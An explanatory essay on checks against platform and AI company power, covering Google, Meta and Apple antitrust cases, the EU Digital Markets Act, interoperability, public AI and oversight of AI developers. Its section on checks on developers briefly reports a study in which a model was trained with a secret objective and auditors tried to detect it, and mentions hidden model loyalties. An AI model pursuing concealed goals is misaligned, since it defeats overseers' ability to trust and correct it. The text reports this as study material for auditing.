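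OpenAI's earlier structure was supposed to let its board control the company, but it failed when the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. In June 2023 Altman had said that people should not trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees may have been right about Altman, but they and Microsoft had more power over the company than the board did.

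## Which limits on platform and AI power have been tried, and do they work?

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make the dismissal last. Most proposals for limiting powerful companies therefore depend on an outsider, such as a court, a regulator or a rival. These proposals limit different kinds of power. For example, an order that makes Google share search data may help another search engine, but it does not stop Google from lobbying.

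### Antitrust cases

Antitrust law, as Americans call competition law, mainly limits market power and a gatekeeper's ability to shut out rivals. Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. To win a case, the government must show that a company has monopoly power in some market and gained or kept it by means other than competing well. A judge then decides what the company must change.

| Case | Main complaint | Result at trial | Late 2026 |
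|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Paying to be the default search engine | Google lost, no breakup | Both sides are appealing |
| Google advertising technology | Forcing publishers to use its software | Google lost, no breakup | Google is appealing |
| Meta | Buying Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won | The FTC is appealing |
| Amazon | Punishing sellers who charge less elsewhere | None yet | Awaiting trial |
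| Apple | Making it hard to leave the iPhone | None yet | Awaiting trial |

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over search in October 2020. Google had paid phone makers and others to make its search engine the default, including an estimated $20 billion to Apple in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled these contracts illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that he considered them exclusive in practice, even where they did not formally forbid other search engines. The contracts closed much of the market to rivals and left them with too few queries to improve their results.

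In September 2025 Mehta announced remedies that last six years:

- **Contracts.** Google may not make exclusive deals for its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or its Gemini chatbot. It may still pay to be the default, for up to a year at a time.
- **Data.** It must give qualified competitors some of its index of the web and some records of what users click.
- **Search results.** It must supply results and advertisements to these competitors for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries.
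- **Advertising.** It must disclose important changes to its advertising auctions, because it had raised prices in ways that advertisers did not notice.

Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, which handles about 20 percent of American searches. He found that Google had kept its monopoly partly through quality and innovation, and that its illegal contracts had not closed Chrome to rivals. He also found that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

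These remedies may not change search much. The simulation by Allcott and colleagues suggests that sharing click data with Bing would hardly affect Google's share, whereas getting people to try Bing would reduce it. Of the two, Mehta ordered only the data sharing. A small search engine might gain more than Bing, since it has less data. The rules on AI may matter most, because they prevent Google from paying a phone maker to install Gemini and no other chatbot. The Department of Justice says they will keep Google from repeating its search tactics with generative AI.

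Both sides appealed in early 2026. Google argues in its brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states want to end the default payments altogether, arguing that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

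Mehta had allowed the payments partly because phone makers and small browser companies depend on them. Vaheesan, who works at the Open Markets Institute, replies that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without the money. He is probably right about Apple, but a small browser company might not survive. The Justice Department and Google asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

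### Why the case against Meta failed

The FTC sued Meta two months after the Justice Department sued Google, arguing that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to avoid competing with them. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the case without deciding whether that was true. Judge James Boasberg held that the law the FTC had used lets it stop only present or imminent violations, so the agency had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now.

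That depended on which apps compete with Meta's. The FTC counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, because people use them to keep up with friends. But by 2025, only 17 percent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram was spent on friends' content. They mostly watched videos, many of them similar to TikTok's. Boasberg also looked at what happened when an app was unavailable, such as when India banned TikTok or when Meta's apps stopped working for several hours in 2021. He concluded that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market as Meta's apps.

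He measured shares by time spent, because most people have several of these free apps. If someone spends two minutes on Instagram and two hours on TikTok, a count of users treats the two apps equally, though Instagram gets less than 2 percent of the time. Meta's share of time was around 30 percent. The FTC's own expert estimated it at 54 percent with YouTube excluded, which was still too low to show a monopoly, since American courts seldom find one below about 70 percent.

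Since the apps are free, the FTC also tried to show that Meta's showing more advertisements was equivalent to a price increase. Boasberg replied that the advertisements had become more relevant and the apps had gained new features. When Meta removed all advertisements for some users, those users spent only 7 percent more time on Facebook.

Google lost because its share of American searches had stayed near 90 percent for years and it was still signing the contracts. Meta's purchases were old, and TikTok had become a serious rival before the trial. A company that can delay a case benefits from the requirement to prove a present monopoly. However, selling Instagram would achieve less if a new rival has already restored competition. The FTC had approved both purchases, and blocking them then would have been much simpler than undoing them a decade later. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust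 Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC asked an appeals court in 2026 to revive the case.

### Breaking up companies or regulating their conduct

The advertising case concerned Google's exchange, where publishers sell advertising space, and its software for managing those sales. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to take the software if they wanted full use of the exchange. Newspapers that depend on advertising were among those that lost money. In September 2026 she ordered changes to Google's conduct but called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

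The Justice Department had warned the judge that Google could still manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect" (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Google answered that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second and must keep working. American enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies (Law360, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*).

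Unlike a breakup, a rule about conduct leaves the owner with a reason to favour one business over another, so somebody has to watch the company. In 2021, for example, in a suit brought by the games company Epic, a judge ordered Apple to let apps link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged up to 27 percent on purchases made through them. At the top rate, a developer who paid another 3 percent to process a card would save nothing compared with Apple's usual 30 percent. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025, more than three years after her first order.

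### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act tells gatekeepers in advance what they may not do. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove that anyone was harmed, which took nearly four years in the Google search case. Several of the duties would help the boot shop, and others protect its customers:

- Amazon may not rank its own boots above similar ones from the shop.
- It may not use the shop's unpublished sales figures to compete with it, or stop it from charging less on another site.
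- Apple and Google must let people remove most preinstalled apps, choose another browser and use other app stores.
- Google and Meta need users' consent to combine personal data from different services.

These rules mainly limit market and infrastructural power. They don't govern which political posts Facebook shows, though a person who can easily leave a service is less exposed to its owner's choices.

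The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue, or 20 percent for repeated offences. It issued the first fines in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making people either accept personalised advertising or pay a subscription. Apple's fine was about 0.15 percent of its yearly revenue, too small to deter much by itself. The threat of further penalties may have had more effect, because Meta later agreed to offer Europeans a version with advertising that is less personalised.

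The best evidence that the Act changes what people see is Waldfogel's finding that Amazon's own products lost about a third of their ranking advantage soon after the EU named the company a gatekeeper. Evidence about users' choices is more mixed. After Apple began asking European iPhone users which browser they wanted, Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France. But Firefox had very few iPhone users to begin with, and Safari remained far ahead.

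Choice screens for search engines have done less. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo found that an earlier one, which Google introduced on European Android phones after losing an EU competition case, barely changed Google's share. A similar measure in Russia had a much larger effect, because many Russians already knew and liked the local search engine Yandex. This agrees with the American experiment, in which few Google users chose Bing until they had tried it.

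Helping rivals can also hurt other businesses. Google said that hotels received up to 30 percent fewer free clicks to their own booking pages after it removed some of its travel features from search results to comply with the Act. Some of that traffic went to large travel sites, including Booking.com, itself a gatekeeper.

A gatekeeper can also follow the rules in a way that makes the new options unattractive. Apple let developers use other app stores if they accepted a fee of €0.50 a year for each installation after the first million. The developer of a free app with five million European users could owe €2 million a year without earning anything. Apple changed these terms under pressure from the Commission, but developers had already lost time.

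The Act does not list chatbots or AI models as a separate kind of service, but it does reach AI through services it already covers. Examples are the order to open Android to rival assistants and the designation of AWS and Azure. The Act also covers search engines and virtual assistants, so the Commission could try to classify a very popular chatbot as one of those. A company that sells a model only to other businesses would be harder to classify this way.

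The United States has no comparable law. The Congressional Research Service describes two bills that did not pass. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned several kinds of self-preferencing. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have stopped large platforms from owning businesses that create a conflict of interest. The second approach is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge each ranking change, but it would forbid some combinations that users like.

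### Interoperability and data portability

Interoperability weakens network effects because people can leave a service without losing touch with friends who stay. The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with smaller messaging services that ask for it. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two, the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket. Users have to switch the feature on. Signal and Threema, which are better-known private messaging apps, declined because they did not want to depend on how WhatsApp handles their users' information.

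So far, the duty has produced a connection that hardly anyone uses. The incumbent messaging service in the earlier example kept its users when the connection worked badly, and WhatsApp may too.

Interoperability can work better when many firms have to take part under one standard. In 2017 Britain's competition authority required the nine largest banks to let customers share account data with other companies. By mid-2025, more than 15 million people and businesses were using services that rely on this sharing. They used the services mostly for payments and managing money rather than for changing banks, so the nine banks have remained large.

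Data portability lets people take copies of their data to other services. Europeans have had a general right to this since 2018. Google has offered a download tool since 2011, and reported about 8 million exports a month in 2021, when well over a billion people used its services. Many of those exports were probably backups. A copy of someone's old Facebook posts is of little use on a network that none of their friends use.

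It is more useful for the boot shop, which needs to take its stock records and customer files with it when it changes cloud provider. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. From January 2027, the companies may no longer charge for the move. The shop would still have to pay someone to rewrite any software that works only on Azure.

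The main objection to interoperability is privacy. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about their users' friends. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and its maker obtained data on up to 87 million people, most of them friends of those users. The data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The risk is real, though companies can also use it as an excuse to keep rivals out. Rules can reduce the risk by limiting which data may move, requiring both services to encrypt it, and letting a regulator exclude services that misuse it. Because the regulator then decides who may connect, a small company that it rejects needs a way to appeal.

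### Public AI and digital sovereignty

A public alternative limits infrastructural power by giving people another system to use. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They published its weights, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. Researchers can inspect it far more closely than most companies' models, and nobody can withdraw it. When it was released, it was well behind the best commercial models.

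Money is the main difficulty. In 2023 an American task force proposed a national computing resource for AI researchers at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The five largest American technology companies are forecast to invest that much about every day and a half in 2026. The European Commission's first plan for very large public-private AI data centres, announced in February 2025, included a fund of €20 billion. By Epoch AI's estimate, that would pay for little more than half of a typical one-gigawatt data centre.

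A public laboratory cannot match this spending, but it may not need to, because the cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. A government could run a model as capable as last year's for schools and hospitals at a modest price. This would protect them from sudden price rises or from being cut off from abroad. It would not protect anyone from the owner of a much more capable model, and it would increase the government's power unless people independent of the government ran it.

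European governments have become more interested in digital sovereignty, the ability to run essential services without depending on foreign companies. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

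The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is making a similar change for about 30,000 employees. It expected to spend €9 million on the move in 2026 and save €15 million a year in licence fees. Staff complained of delays and lost emails. Office software is one of the easiest technologies to replace. In 2025 American companies held about 70 percent of the European cloud market and European companies about 15 percent. Supporters of a plan called EuroStack estimated that independence in chips, cloud computing and software would cost €300 billion over ten years. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group that technology companies fund, put the cost above €5 trillion. The two estimates assume very different amounts of replacement, and both groups had a stake in the result.

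### Bargaining over data

AI companies need text, pictures and other information that millions of people produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that these people bargain as a group. Journalists, artists or patients would appoint an organisation to negotiate with AI companies over payment, limits on use and reporting duties.

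The argument is that competition pushes the price of a product towards the cost of making one more copy, which for information is almost nothing. The value then goes to whoever can process information on a large scale, and the people who produce it have less reason to keep doing so. Vincent and colleagues fear that this could leave information, money and market power in very few hands.

Newspapers can ask an AI company for more money if they bargain as a group. Suppose 1,000 newspapers' archives are worth $100 million to the company, and any 999 of them are worth $99.99 million. A newspaper that bargains alone can ask for at most $10,000, because the company would lose only that much without it. Together, the newspapers can ask for up to $100,000 each. But if 100 newspapers stay out of the group, and those 100 archives alone are worth $80 million, the other 900 can ask for no more than $20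 million, or about $22,000 each.

The proposal therefore works only if nearly everyone joins and companies are prevented from copying what they could buy. Competition law is another obstacle because sellers who agree on a price can be an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to exempt such groups. They consider collective bargaining the shortest path to a less concentrated market and "perhaps" the only one, but they offer no example of a group that has achieved this against a leading AI company.

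The closest example is a lawsuit against Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors had leverage because Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was lawful. The settlement equals only about two weeks of Anthropic's computing costs at its spending rate a year later. A small developer could not have paid it, so expensive data might reduce the number of competitors even while authors earned more.

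### Checks on AI developers

Some limits are meant to stop the people who run an AI company from misusing its models. They matter most for dangers that competition would not reveal, such as a model with a hidden loyalty to its maker. A few are now law, but others are still promises.

| Limit | Law or promise? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents | Law in California; the EU requires safety measures and incident reports | Companies largely write their own plans |
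| Testing by outsiders before release | Mostly a promise | The company decides what outsiders may examine |
| Protecting employees who report dangers | Law in California and the EU | Some employees and dangers are not covered |
| Requiring several people to approve sensitive changes | Promise | The owner may be able to change the rule |

How much outside testers can discover depends heavily on their access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested new models under voluntary agreements, but they may hesitate to criticise companies whose permission they need.

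Employees can see things that inspectors miss. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it. California's law, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. It defines such dangers mainly by deaths and property damage, so it might not protect an engineer who reported that a model secretly favoured the chief executive's political allies.

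Requiring several people to approve a change would make secret manipulation harder. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without permission. Users noticed the change only because it was so clumsy. xAI promised to publish the instructions and to require a review of every change.

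Such a rule restrains employees better than owners. American nuclear missile crews work under a two-person rule, but the president alone can order a launch. An AI company's owner could likewise dismiss reviewers or appoint friends to the role. Only a law, or an agreement that outsiders can enforce in court, would bind the owner too.

### Would limits slow innovation or help China?

Google told Judge Mehta that the Justice Department's proposals would cripple its ability to innovate. Its executives have also told the Trump administration that technology companies need lighter regulation to stay ahead of China, according to the ABA Journal's *Antitrust Law*. Critics say the companies exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid antitrust cases.

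The history of the Bell System, America's telephone monopoly, gives the critics some support. In 1956 the company had to license its existing patents free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out rivals. After the government broke up the company in 1984, the number and variety of telecommunications patents increased. Patents are only a rough measure of innovation, and telephone networks differ from AI laboratories, but these cases count against the idea that strong remedies generally stop progress.

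Rules can delay products, however. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their American release, and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Some of that delay may have been meant to put pressure on the EU. But investors clearly did not expect the search remedies to cripple Google, because Alphabet's share price rose by 45 percent in the year after them, as ABC News reports. Investors were also excited about AI, so the rise does not prove that the remedies were harmless. Critics can also cite it as evidence that the remedies were feeble.

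Whether a limit helps China depends on what it takes away from American companies. Banning exclusive contracts for search engines does not take chips or researchers from Google, and it may help other American AI companies reach customers. Splitting a company's laboratory from the cloud business that pays for it could slow the laboratory. China has also restricted its own companies. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market power, during a crackdown that frightened investors, but Alibaba still later published some of the world's most widely used open-weight models.

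### Are democratic institutions too weak?

The legal scholar Scott Veitch makes a more radical objection in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025), arguing that law is losing control over AI because autonomous systems are not legal persons. They have no intentions in the legal sense and do not fear punishment, so their behaviour is neither legal nor illegal, and no government, democratic or authoritarian, can hold them to account. Companies also move between countries more easily than regulators do, and governments that buy AI for surveillance have little wish to expose it.

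This seems too sweeping. Dogs and factory machines aren't legal persons either, but courts hold their owners responsible. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions when it misinformed a passenger about a refund. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. Veitch's argument is stronger for AI agents that run across many computers in several countries and have no owner a court can find.

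Courts are also slow, and judges lack expertise. Mehta wrote that courts need "a healthy dose of humility" because judges are not economic or industry experts (*Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* (Rinehart, 2025)). His caution is understandable, but it favours companies that already have power. Vincent and colleagues add that AI companies can use their political influence to weaken regulation. Yet courts have ruled against Google twice, and European rules have made Apple, Amazon and Meta change what they do, though the law has seldom taken away much of these companies' power.

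Slow enforcement is a bigger problem in AI than in search. The Google search case began in October 2020 and was still awaiting argument on appeal six years later. AI developers have rarely stayed on the economic frontier for more than a few months, so a court that took six years to rule on an AI company might be judging a market that no longer existed, as nearly happened with Meta. Rules set in advance can take effect sooner, but the Digital Markets Act had applied to gatekeepers for more than two and a half years before the Commission named any gatekeepers for cloud computing.
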